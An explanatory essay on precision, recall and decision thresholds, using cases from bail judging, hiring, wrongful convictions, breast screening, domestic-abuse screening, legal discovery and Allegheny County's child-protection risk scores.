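New York's judges did not have this model's predictions. A judge who sees a score and also knows something it leaves out might do better than the judge or the score alone. Angelova and her co-authors tested this on 37,855 cases decided by 62 judges between 2016 and 2020. These judges received a risk assessment with a recommendation, and they overrode the recommendation in 18% of cases.

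The researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate, so that a lenient judge would not count as a bad predictor merely for releasing more people. To estimate what detained defendants would have done, they plotted each judge's release rate against the rate of misconduct (missing a court date or being arrested again) among the people that judge released. They then extended the line to the point where a judge would release everyone.

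They estimated that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and 69% did worse than they would have by choosing at random. On average, overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points. Without the random assignment of judges, they could have concluded only that the share doing worse than the algorithm was between 0% and 98%.

The misconduct rate among released defendants was 15.9%, but the researchers estimate that it would have been only 14.7% if judges had released everybody. The judges were therefore detaining people less risky than average. Since 83% of defendants were released, the two rates imply a misconduct risk of about 9% among the detained, which would make about 91% of detentions wrongful flags. That figure is very uncertain because the 14.7% has a standard error of one point, and a change of that size would move the 9% by about six points.

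The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm, and judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second. In a survey, the better judges said they gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the weaker ones gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. A blanket ban on overrides would lose the better judges' knowledge. A court could instead track what happens after each judge's overrides and restrict overrides by judges who consistently do worse than the score.

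### Admitting some people at random

An employer can learn about rejected applicants by interviewing a random sample of them. Suppose it rejects 950 of 1,000 applicants on their CVs, then interviews 50 of the 950 and finds that 4 meet its standard. The best estimate is that it rejected 76 suitable people, though with so few interviews the true number could plausibly be from about 20 to 180. The employers in the integrity-test study hired people whatever their scores, so researchers could estimate both recall and the false positive rate. Audits using invented CVs avoid the problem because the researchers decide in advance who is better qualified.

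Random decisions are harder to defend in court, and Valdrighi and colleagues note the ethical objection to deciding bail by a coin flip. The objection is strongest against detaining people at random. If judges instead released a random few of the defendants just above the threshold for detention, no defendant would be worse off than under the usual rule, but the public would bear the additional risk.

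#### Exploring uncertain applicants

An employer can also choose applicants partly for what it would learn from them. Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025), in *Hiring as Exploration*, tested this idea on 88,666 applications to a large American company for jobs in fields such as consulting and data science. Recruiters rejected 95% of applicants at the CV stage, and the company hired about 10% of those it interviewed.

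The researchers compared two algorithms. A standard one picked the applicants with the highest estimated chance of being hired if interviewed, and an exploratory one picked those with the highest *plausible* chance. If one applicant's chance is between 8% and 12% and another's is between 2% and 14%, the standard algorithm picks the first, whose midpoint is higher, and the exploratory one picks the second, whose upper limit is higher. Interviewing the second applicant then provides information about similar applicants in future.

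| Who chose the interviewees | Estimated share hired | Share of interviewees who were Black or Hispanic |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 10% | 9.4% |
| Standard algorithm | 32% | 4.2% |
| Exploratory algorithm | 27% | 24.3% |

With 50 interviews for every 1,000 applicants, recruiters would find about 5 people whom the company would hire, and the standard algorithm would find about 16. On these estimates, recruiters were rejecting at least 11 such people per 1,000 applicants. The exploratory algorithm found fewer than the standard one, but still far more than the recruiters. It also selected many more people from groups about which the company had little data. A company that never interviews people from these groups can't discover that its system has underestimated them.

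These results come from a simulation on past records. The algorithms could learn only from applicants whom recruiters had interviewed, so the researchers had to estimate the success of everyone else. They assumed that applicants with similar CVs would do equally well in interviews, which is reasonable here because recruiters saw little beyond the CV. The company also assigned applicants to recruiters at random, and those who got past strict recruiters did no better than those who got past lenient ones. "Success" meant meeting the company's hiring standard and accepting the job, so any bias at the interview stage would carry over into the results.

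### Following up rejected applicants

Employers could also check how the people they rejected fared later. If many did the same job well elsewhere, the filter was probably too strict. A bank could check whether applicants it refused repaid loans from other lenders. These checks would tend to overstate the number of mistaken rejections, because they cover only people whom somebody else accepted, and those people are likely to be better candidates than the others who were rejected.

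Following up detained defendants is less useful because detention prevents the behaviour the judge was trying to predict. A defendant who commits no crime after leaving jail may have been harmless all along, or may have changed. One who does commit a crime may have done so because detention made them lose a job or a home.

### Estimates of wrongful convictions and acquittals

Trials are different because they concern a past event, and new evidence can sometimes show what happened. A convicted person also has a strong reason to look for that evidence. Nobody has a similar reason to prove that an acquitted person was guilty, and the rule against trying someone twice generally prevents courts from investigating. False convictions are therefore easier to find than false acquittals. Laudan counts more than two dozen careful studies of false convictions, but virtually no well-designed studies of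 false acquittals.

Of the people arrested for violent crime in the United States in 2008, about 360,000 were convicted and 232,000 were not. He tentatively estimates that about 11,000 of those convicted (3%) were innocent and about 93,000 of those not convicted (40%) were guilty.

Laudan calls these the false positive and false negative rates, but he divides by the number of people convicted and the number not convicted. In the terms used here, his figures imply a precision of 97%, a recall of 79% (349,000 of 442,000 guilty people) and a false positive rate of about 7% (11,000 of 150,000 innocent people). So an innocent person's chance of conviction after arrest would be more than twice what Laudan's 3% false positive rate might suggest.

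The estimate of wrongful acquittals is very weak. Only about 15,000 of the 232,000 were acquitted at trial, and Laudan assumes that three-quarters of those acquitted were guilty. He bases this partly on a survey in which American judges considered most acquittals close cases, and partly on Scottish homicide trials, where 71% of acquittals were "not proven". But a jury or judge who suspects that a defendant is guilty may be wrong.

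Most of the supposed misses are among the other 217,000, whose charges prosecutors or judges dropped. From surveys of prosecutors, Laudan estimates that 56% of these cases ended for reasons unrelated to innocence, such as a lack of staff or a defendant's agreement to testify against someone else. He then assumes that two-thirds of those people were guilty, because juries convict two-thirds of the people tried for violent crimes. But he also believes three-quarters of the people juries acquit are guilty, which would make about 92% of those tried guilty. Using 92% for the dropped cases would raise his overall figure from 40% to 53%, and using 50% would lower it to 31%. None of these percentages comes from checking whether the people had committed the crimes, so they are poor grounds for his conclusion that the standard of proof needs "drastic re-adjustment".

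## When missing a case is the worse error

Laudan's critics would reject a low threshold for convictions, but the same threshold is much easier to defend when a flag leads only to another test or an offer of help. Doctors who screen for cancer call back several healthy people for every one who is ill, and it would be a mistake to make them as strict as a criminal court.

### Three conditions for putting recall first

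Recall should take priority over precision when:

1. A miss does grave harm that nobody can undo.
2. A flag leads to something mild, reversible or helpful.
3. An accurate second test comes before anything more burdensome.

The third condition has a large effect on the threshold. Suppose treating a healthy patient does 100 units of harm and treating a sick one does 1,000 units of good. If doctors treated everyone they flagged, the cost rule would set the threshold at a 9% chance of illness (100 / 1,100). Now suppose they give flagged patients another test before treating them. The test does 1 unit of harm, confirms 95% of sick patients and wrongly confirms 1% of healthy ones. Flagging a healthy patient then does 2 units of harm on average, 1 from the test and 1 from the small risk of needless treatment, and the threshold falls to about 0.2%.

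The second test must add new evidence, as a biopsy does by examining cells that a scan can't show. A police officer who reviews a face match only checks the same resemblance that the software measured.

### Breast screening in England

England's health service invites women aged 50 to 70 for a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, every three years. Women whose images look suspicious return for further tests. The table combines figures from Healthcare Management's *NHS England data reveals record breast screening level* with a total implied by NHS England's *Women attending first NHS mammogram hits 10-year high as thousands more cancers* (2026).

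| England, 2023–24 | Women |
|---|---|
| Screened | about 1.95 million |
| Called back for further tests | 68,664 |
| Called back and found to have cancer | 16,677 |
| Called back and not found to have cancer | 51,987 |

The mammogram's precision was 24%, and its false positive rate was about 2.7%. If a suspicious image had led straight to surgery, about 52,000 women without a cancer diagnosis would have had an operation in one year. Instead, they had more tests and an anxious wait. The Northern Ireland Breast Screening Programme (2026) reports that 98.7% of women who needed further tests were offered an appointment within three weeks of their mammogram.

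NHS England acknowledges that mammograms sometimes miss a cancer, but doesn't say how often. A screening programme can estimate its misses by counting the cancers that doctors diagnose between one mammogram and the next.

The second test can't prevent *overdiagnosis*, which means finding a real cancer that would never have caused harm. A biopsy confirms the cancer, so it counts as a true positive, but the woman goes through treatment she didn't need. That treatment is usually surgery. Of 468 women with invasive cancers found by screening in Northern Ireland in 2023–24, 387 had breast-conserving surgery and 61 had a mastectomy.

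The Independent UK Panel on Breast Cancer Screening estimated in *The Benefits and Harms of Breast Cancer Screening* (2012) that for every 10,000 women invited to screening for 20 years from the age of 50, 681 would be diagnosed with cancer, 129 of them would be overdiagnosed, and 43 deaths from breast cancer would be prevented, or three women overdiagnosed for each death prevented. The estimate relies on old trials and is uncertain. If the same share (19%) of the 16,677 cancers in England were overdiagnosed, that would be about 3,200 women, and precision for harmful cancers would be about 20% instead of 24%.

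Overdiagnosis is a reason to be more cautious about treating some cancers. It is a weaker reason to call back fewer women, because a stricter reading of mammograms would also miss dangerous tumours.

### Victims of domestic abuse

In parts of the United States, police officers who attend a domestic violence call ask the victim 11 questions known as the Lethality Screen, including whether her partner has threatened to kill her. If the answers suggest high danger, the officer phones a helpline and invites her to speak to an advocate, though she can refuse.

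*The Lethality Screen* (Messing, Campbell and colleagues, 2017) tested the questions on women in Oklahoma. The screen flagged more than 90% of those who later suffered near-fatal violence, but also nearly 80% of those who did not.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 women will suffer such violence. With a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 80%, the screen flags 90 of them and 720 other women, for a precision of 11%. Making eight unneeded phone calls for each needed one is reasonable when missing a case could lead to a death, but the same answers would be a terrible basis for jailing the partners of all 810 women.

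With precision that low, the helpline might do better without the screen. Offering the call to all 1,000 women would add only 190 calls and would reach the 10 women at risk whom the screen misses, so a service with enough advocates should probably do that. A service that can help only 200 women has to rank them and set a stricter threshold, so it will miss more of those in danger.

### Documents that the other side is entitled to see

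In a lawsuit, each side may have to give the other its relevant documents, including those that damage its own case. A missed document can change the outcome, and the other side may never learn that it existed. A wrongly flagged document usually takes up a minute or two of a lawyer's time, because somebody reads each document before handing it over.

Lawyers can easily overestimate their recall. Blair and Maron (1985), in *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System*, studied searches of about 40,000 documents in a large lawsuit. The lawyers believed they were finding at least 75% of the relevant documents, but they found about 20% on average. Precision was 79%, so most of what they opened was relevant, which may have reassured them.

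A law firm can estimate how many relevant documents its search missed by reading a random sample of those it set aside, as an employer can with rejected applicants. Suppose software flags 4,000 of 100,000 documents and 800 of those prove relevant. The lawyers then read 1,000 of the other 96,000 and find 2 relevant ones. The best estimate is that the search missed 192 relevant documents, for a recall of 81%. But with only 2 found, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 20 to 700, which would put recall between 53% and 98%. A firm that reports only that 99.8% of the sample was irrelevant hides this uncertainty.

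The low threshold is for deciding which documents to read, but handing one over needs a higher threshold. If a firm mistakenly sends its opponent a client's confidential letter or a stranger's medical records, it can't make the opponent forget what was in them.

### Innocent people in prison

A review of old convictions looks for innocent prisoners, and flagging a case means deciding to investigate it. A mistaken flag mostly wastes investigators' time, while a miss leaves an innocent person in prison.

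Suppose an investigation takes 100 hours and a prisoner has ten years left to serve, or about 87,600 hours. If an hour of wrongful imprisonment were only as bad as an hour of an investigator's work, and the investigation were certain to free an innocent prisoner, it would be worthwhile if the chance of innocence were at least about 0.1%. If the investigation had only a one-in-ten chance of freeing an innocent prisoner, the threshold would still be only about 1%.

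When a review body misses a wrongful conviction, an innocent person can stay in prison. Andrew Malkinson spent 17 years in prison for a rape in Greater Manchester that he did not commit. By 2007, forensic scientists had found another man's DNA on the victim's clothing. The Criminal Cases Review Commission, which investigates possible miscarriages of justice, still rejected two applications from him before sending his case to the Court of Appeal. The court quashed his conviction in 2023.

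Virginia instead tested preserved evidence from convictions between 1973 and 1987 without first trying to guess who was innocent. *Post-Conviction DNA Testing and Wrongful Conviction* (Roman, Walsh and colleagues, 2012) reports that the tests ruled out the convicted person as the source of incriminating evidence in 5% of the homicide and sexual assault cases. Such a result alone doesn't always prove innocence, but the 5% rate is five times the 1% threshold for an investigation.

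Reopening a case can distress the victim, and no review body can investigate every case, so these bodies have reason to rank cases and begin with inexpensive checks. A low threshold for investigation doesn't free everyone whose case is investigated, because a court still has to decide whether to quash the conviction.

### Child-protection scores in Allegheny County

Child protection meets the first condition. According to Allegheny County's *Hello Baby*, almost 80% of the children who died from abuse or neglect in the Pennsylvania county between 2009 and 2016 were under three. Whether child protection meets the second condition depends on what the agency does with a flag.

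Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, must investigate the most serious child welfare reports it receives. For the others, call screeners decide whether to investigate. Since August 2016 they have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which draws on county records to estimate the chance that a court will remove a child from home within two years. The tool gives each report a score from 1 to 20.

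In 2020 the county launched Hello Baby, which uses a separate model to offer help to families with newborns. Vaithianathan, Benavides-Prado and colleagues (2025), in *Using a Predictive Risk Model to Prioritize Families for Prevention Services*, tested that model on 13,155 births. The figures for the first version of the screening tool come from the Allegheny County Department of Human Services report *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019).

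| | Screening tool, first version | Hello Baby, top tier |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Reports to the hotline | All newborns, unless parents opt out |
| Base rate | 9.7% removed within two years | 1.8% removed by age three |
| Share flagged | 24% | 5% |
| Precision | 22% | 20% |
| Recall | 55% | 54% |
| What a flag leads to | An investigation, unless a supervisor overrides it | An offer of intensive, voluntary help |

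(The Hello Baby paper swaps the labels for precision and recall.)

The two flags are almost equally reliable, but they impose very different burdens. Of every 100 Hello Baby families in the top tier, about 80 would not have had a child removed, and the main harm is that these families may take places from others in greater need. In the screening tool's mandatory band, 78 of every 100 reports led by default to an investigation, with no removal in the next two years.

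Some of those 78 families may still have needed help, and help may have prevented some removals. The county's decisions also influence who loses a child. Sarah Morris, a lawyer quoted in ABA Journal's *Does artificial intelligence discriminate in child neglect case assessments?*, calls this a feedback loop because the tool predicts what a possibly biased system will do.

Lowering the tool's threshold would not help children whom nobody has reported. The mandatory band included 60 of 123 reports (49%) linked to a child's death or near-death. But *Implementing the Hello Baby Prevention Program in Allegheny County* (Vaithianathan, Putnam-Hornstein and Benavides-Prado, 2020) reports that over half of such incidents in the county had no earlier referral. If the tool flagged in advance 49% of the incidents that did have one, it would reach less than a quarter of the total. That estimate is optimistic,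 because only 18 of the 123 incidents happened more than 50 days after the report.

#### What has become of the tool

Allegheny County still uses the software, according to its *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*. Under the current rules (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024), a score of 18 to 20 leads to an investigation by default if any child in the home is under 16. A score of 12 or less means no investigation by default, but only if every child is at least seven. The minimum age of seven makes sense because missed abuse is more likely to kill a baby than an older child. Supervisors can override both defaults and regularly do.

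The county's review found that before the county used the tool, screeners investigated almost half of the lowest-risk reports and dismissed a quarter of the highest-risk ones. A better ranking could therefore reduce both errors, as it could for New York's bail judges. The review also cites a study in which the gap between investigation rates for Black and white children in the highest-risk reports fell from 10.6 percentage points to 1.8.

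WHYY's *An algorithm that screens for child neglect raises concerns* reports that Carnegie Mellon University researchers found the tool flagged a disproportionate number of Black children for mandatory investigation in its first years. Both findings can be true, because Black children made up 37% of those referred but 51% of those flagged for mandatory investigation in the first version's data, while screeners working without the tool may have treated children with similar scores even less equally.

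According to PBS, Illinois dropped its own predictive tool, and in 2022 Oregon replaced one inspired by Allegheny's with a structured checklist. The ABA Journal counted at least 11 states where some agency had adopted predictive algorithms by late 2023.

A new threshold may also change less than its designers expect. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Wildeman (2026) used transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that the caseworkers ignored mid-range scores, considered extreme ones and seldom changed a decision to match the score.

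### One score with several thresholds

Suppose a defendant awaiting trial has a 20% risk of committing a violent crime, and such a crime does 100 units of harm. A court could offer help with housing and drug treatment, require regular supervision, or detain the defendant. The burdens and effects in the table are invented. The threshold for each response is its burden divided by the harm it would prevent if the defendant were certain to offend.

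| Response | Burden | Share of crimes prevented | Threshold | Expected harm prevented at 20% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offer of help | 2 | 20% | 10% | 4 |
| Supervision | 10 | 30% | 33% | 6 |
| Detention | 60 | 90% | 67% | 18 |

The offer prevents 4 units of expected harm for a burden of 2, so the court should make it. Detention would prevent more crime, but it would impose 60 units of burden to prevent 18 units of harm. The risk estimate is 20% in every row, so the court can't choose between the options by asking only whether 20% is "high risk".

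These thresholds compare each response with doing nothing. If the court can choose only one response, detention must also do better than the milder options. With these figures, a good alternative raises the risk threshold for detention from 67% to about 83%.

The help must also work. If it prevented only 5% of crimes instead of 20%, the threshold for offering it would be 40%, and the court should not spend the money on this defendant. Vaithianathan and colleagues accept that Hello Baby's value depends on whether its help works for very high-risk families. They cite a review of randomised trials in which only two programmes significantly reduced child maltreatment, and later versions of both had mixed results.

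Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Fiscal Year 2026-27 Needs-Based Plan & Budget* (2025) reports that an independent evaluation found fewer investigations and confirmed cases among families with babies after Hello Baby began. This is encouraging, but a before-and-after comparison can't separate the programme's effects from those of other changes in those years.

### When a mild flag turns out not to be mild

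Critics object that agencies underestimate the burden of a flag, especially when they describe it as a precaution. An investigation is one such burden. All Virginia News' *About 1 in 13 Virginia CPS referrals in fiscal 2026 led to* (2026) reports 8,090 child-protection investigations in Virginia in the year to June 2026. Officials found abuse or neglect in 2,512 (31%). In the other 5,578, the government investigated a family's home life without making such a finding.

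Andrew and Lauren Hackney took their seven-month-old daughter to a Pittsburgh-area hospital in 2021 because she was dehydrated. Allegheny County took her into custody, and almost two years later they were still waiting to get her back. According to their lawyer, a caseworker told them that "the machine" had labelled them high risk. The county says that investigators and caseworkers never see the score, so it may have had no part in the decision to remove her. But even if the score led only to the investigation, the investigation could have led to the removal.

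Both parents have disabilities, and their lawyer filed a discrimination complaint. Fortune (2023) reported that the US Justice Department had been examining whether the tool disadvantages such families. According to an ACLU analysis reported by Youth Today, using county mental health services can raise a family's score. A parent who seeks treatment may then be more likely to face an investigation than one who goes without it. Emily Putnam-Hornstein, one of the tool's developers, replies that every child-welfare risk assessment she knows of considers mental health and substance use.

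Information gathered to help people can also reach the police. *Moms of Black Newborns Often Flagged to Police Over Drug Use Claims* (Walter, 2026) reports that child welfare agencies referred Black families to law enforcement 14,000 times without confirming the claims against them. These cases often began with unreliable drug tests in hospitals. Similarly, in *Nicholson v. Williams* (2002), a federal judge found that New York City had removed children from mothers because the mothers were victims of domestic abuse.

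Critics of Hello Baby fear the same drift. NCCPR, a group that campaigns against removing children from their families unnecessarily, objects that the county includes families unless they remember to opt out. The programme's workers must also report any abuse or neglect they see, so a family that accepts help lets in someone who may have to report them.

The county's defenders reply that the opt-out covers only the scoring, and that parents must agree before they receive any services. The model does not use health records. Vaithianathan and colleagues cite research suggesting that if home visits lead to extra reports, the effect is small and the benefits of prevention outweigh it. The county has also begun giving help during investigations without opening a case. In 2024–25, 1,759 families received such help, and 1,383 (79%) avoided a case. The county attributes this to the help but does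 not compare these families with similar ones who received none.

The calculation can include the chance that an offer of help leads to punishment. In the example above, the offer had a burden of 2 and a threshold of 10%. Suppose it also has a 5% chance of leading to an investigation that does 20 units of harm. The burden rises to 3 and the threshold to 15%, so the offer is still justified at a risk of 20%. If the chance of an investigation is 15%, the burden is 5 and the threshold 25%, and the agency should not make the offer at that risk.

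An agency that wants to use a low threshold should track how many of the people it flags for help later face an investigation, the removal of a child or an arrest, and compare that rate with the rate among similar people it did not flag. It can lower the rate by keeping the scores away from police and investigators, deleting them after a fixed time and letting people refuse help without penalty. Workers would still have to report a child in danger, so being flagged would still carry some risk.
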